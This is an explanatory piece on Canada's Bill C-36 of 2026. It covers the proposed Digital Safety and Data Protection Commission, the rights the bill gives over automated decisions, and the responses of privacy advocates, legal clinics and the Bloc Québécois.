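Bill C-36 would move oversight of companies from the privacy commissioner to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. Cabinet would appoint its five members and designate one as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. An applicant whose lender ignored her request for an explanation would complain to that commissioner, who could issue a notice proposing an order or a penalty. Either party could ask the Commission, to which the commissioner would belong, to review the outcome, and could then appeal to the Federal Court.

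The maximum administrative penalty would be the same as in Bill C-11. Geist argued that changing the enforcer undercuts the new bill's stronger powers. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which would lose the enforcement role, welcomed those powers, along with the recognition of privacy as a fundamental right and the requirement for impact assessments. Scassa's 2020 warnings about government appointments and underfunding were about Bill C-11, but they apply equally to the Commission.

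The Canadian Civil Liberties Association disagreed with the government about how much Bill C-36 would add. In *Proposed Bill C-36 Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act Erodes Federal Privacy*, published the day after the bill was tabled, the association argued that many of the bill's supposed benefits restate existing law, citing the right of deletion, protections for children and the ban on some inappropriate uses of data. This objection applies less well to the automated decision clauses, because PIPEDA has no express duty to explain an automated result and no right to put a case to a human reviewer. In its headline, the association also made the broader charge that the bill fails to meaningfully address well-documented harms from AI. The bill does not require anyone to test models for bias, which gives that charge some support.

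In *Bill C-36* (2026), the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC), a legal clinic at the University of Ottawa, set out the case for replacing PIPEDA. It observed that PIPEDA was not designed for automated decision systems, large-scale profiling or inferred data, meaning facts that a company works out about people instead of collecting from them, such as credit scores. The clinic also pointed to PIPEDA's heavy reliance on consent, much of which Bill C-36 would keep.

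Even if Parliament passes the bill, people may wait a long time to use the new rights. The Commission that would enforce them does not yet exist, and the clauses creating it are in a separate bill, C-34. On 24 June, Geist (2026) wrote that the law's biggest challenge was the long sequence of steps before it could take effect.

Bill C-36 was awaiting second reading when Parliament rose for the summer on 18 June 2026, and no debate had been listed at that stage (Parliament of Canada, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, 2026). On 1 December, Morin reported for the Quebec radio station CFNJ that members of Parliament were beginning to study the bill (*Le projet de loi C-36 à l'étude*, 2026). The Bloc Québécois agreed with it in principle but objected that the new commissioner would answer only to the government.
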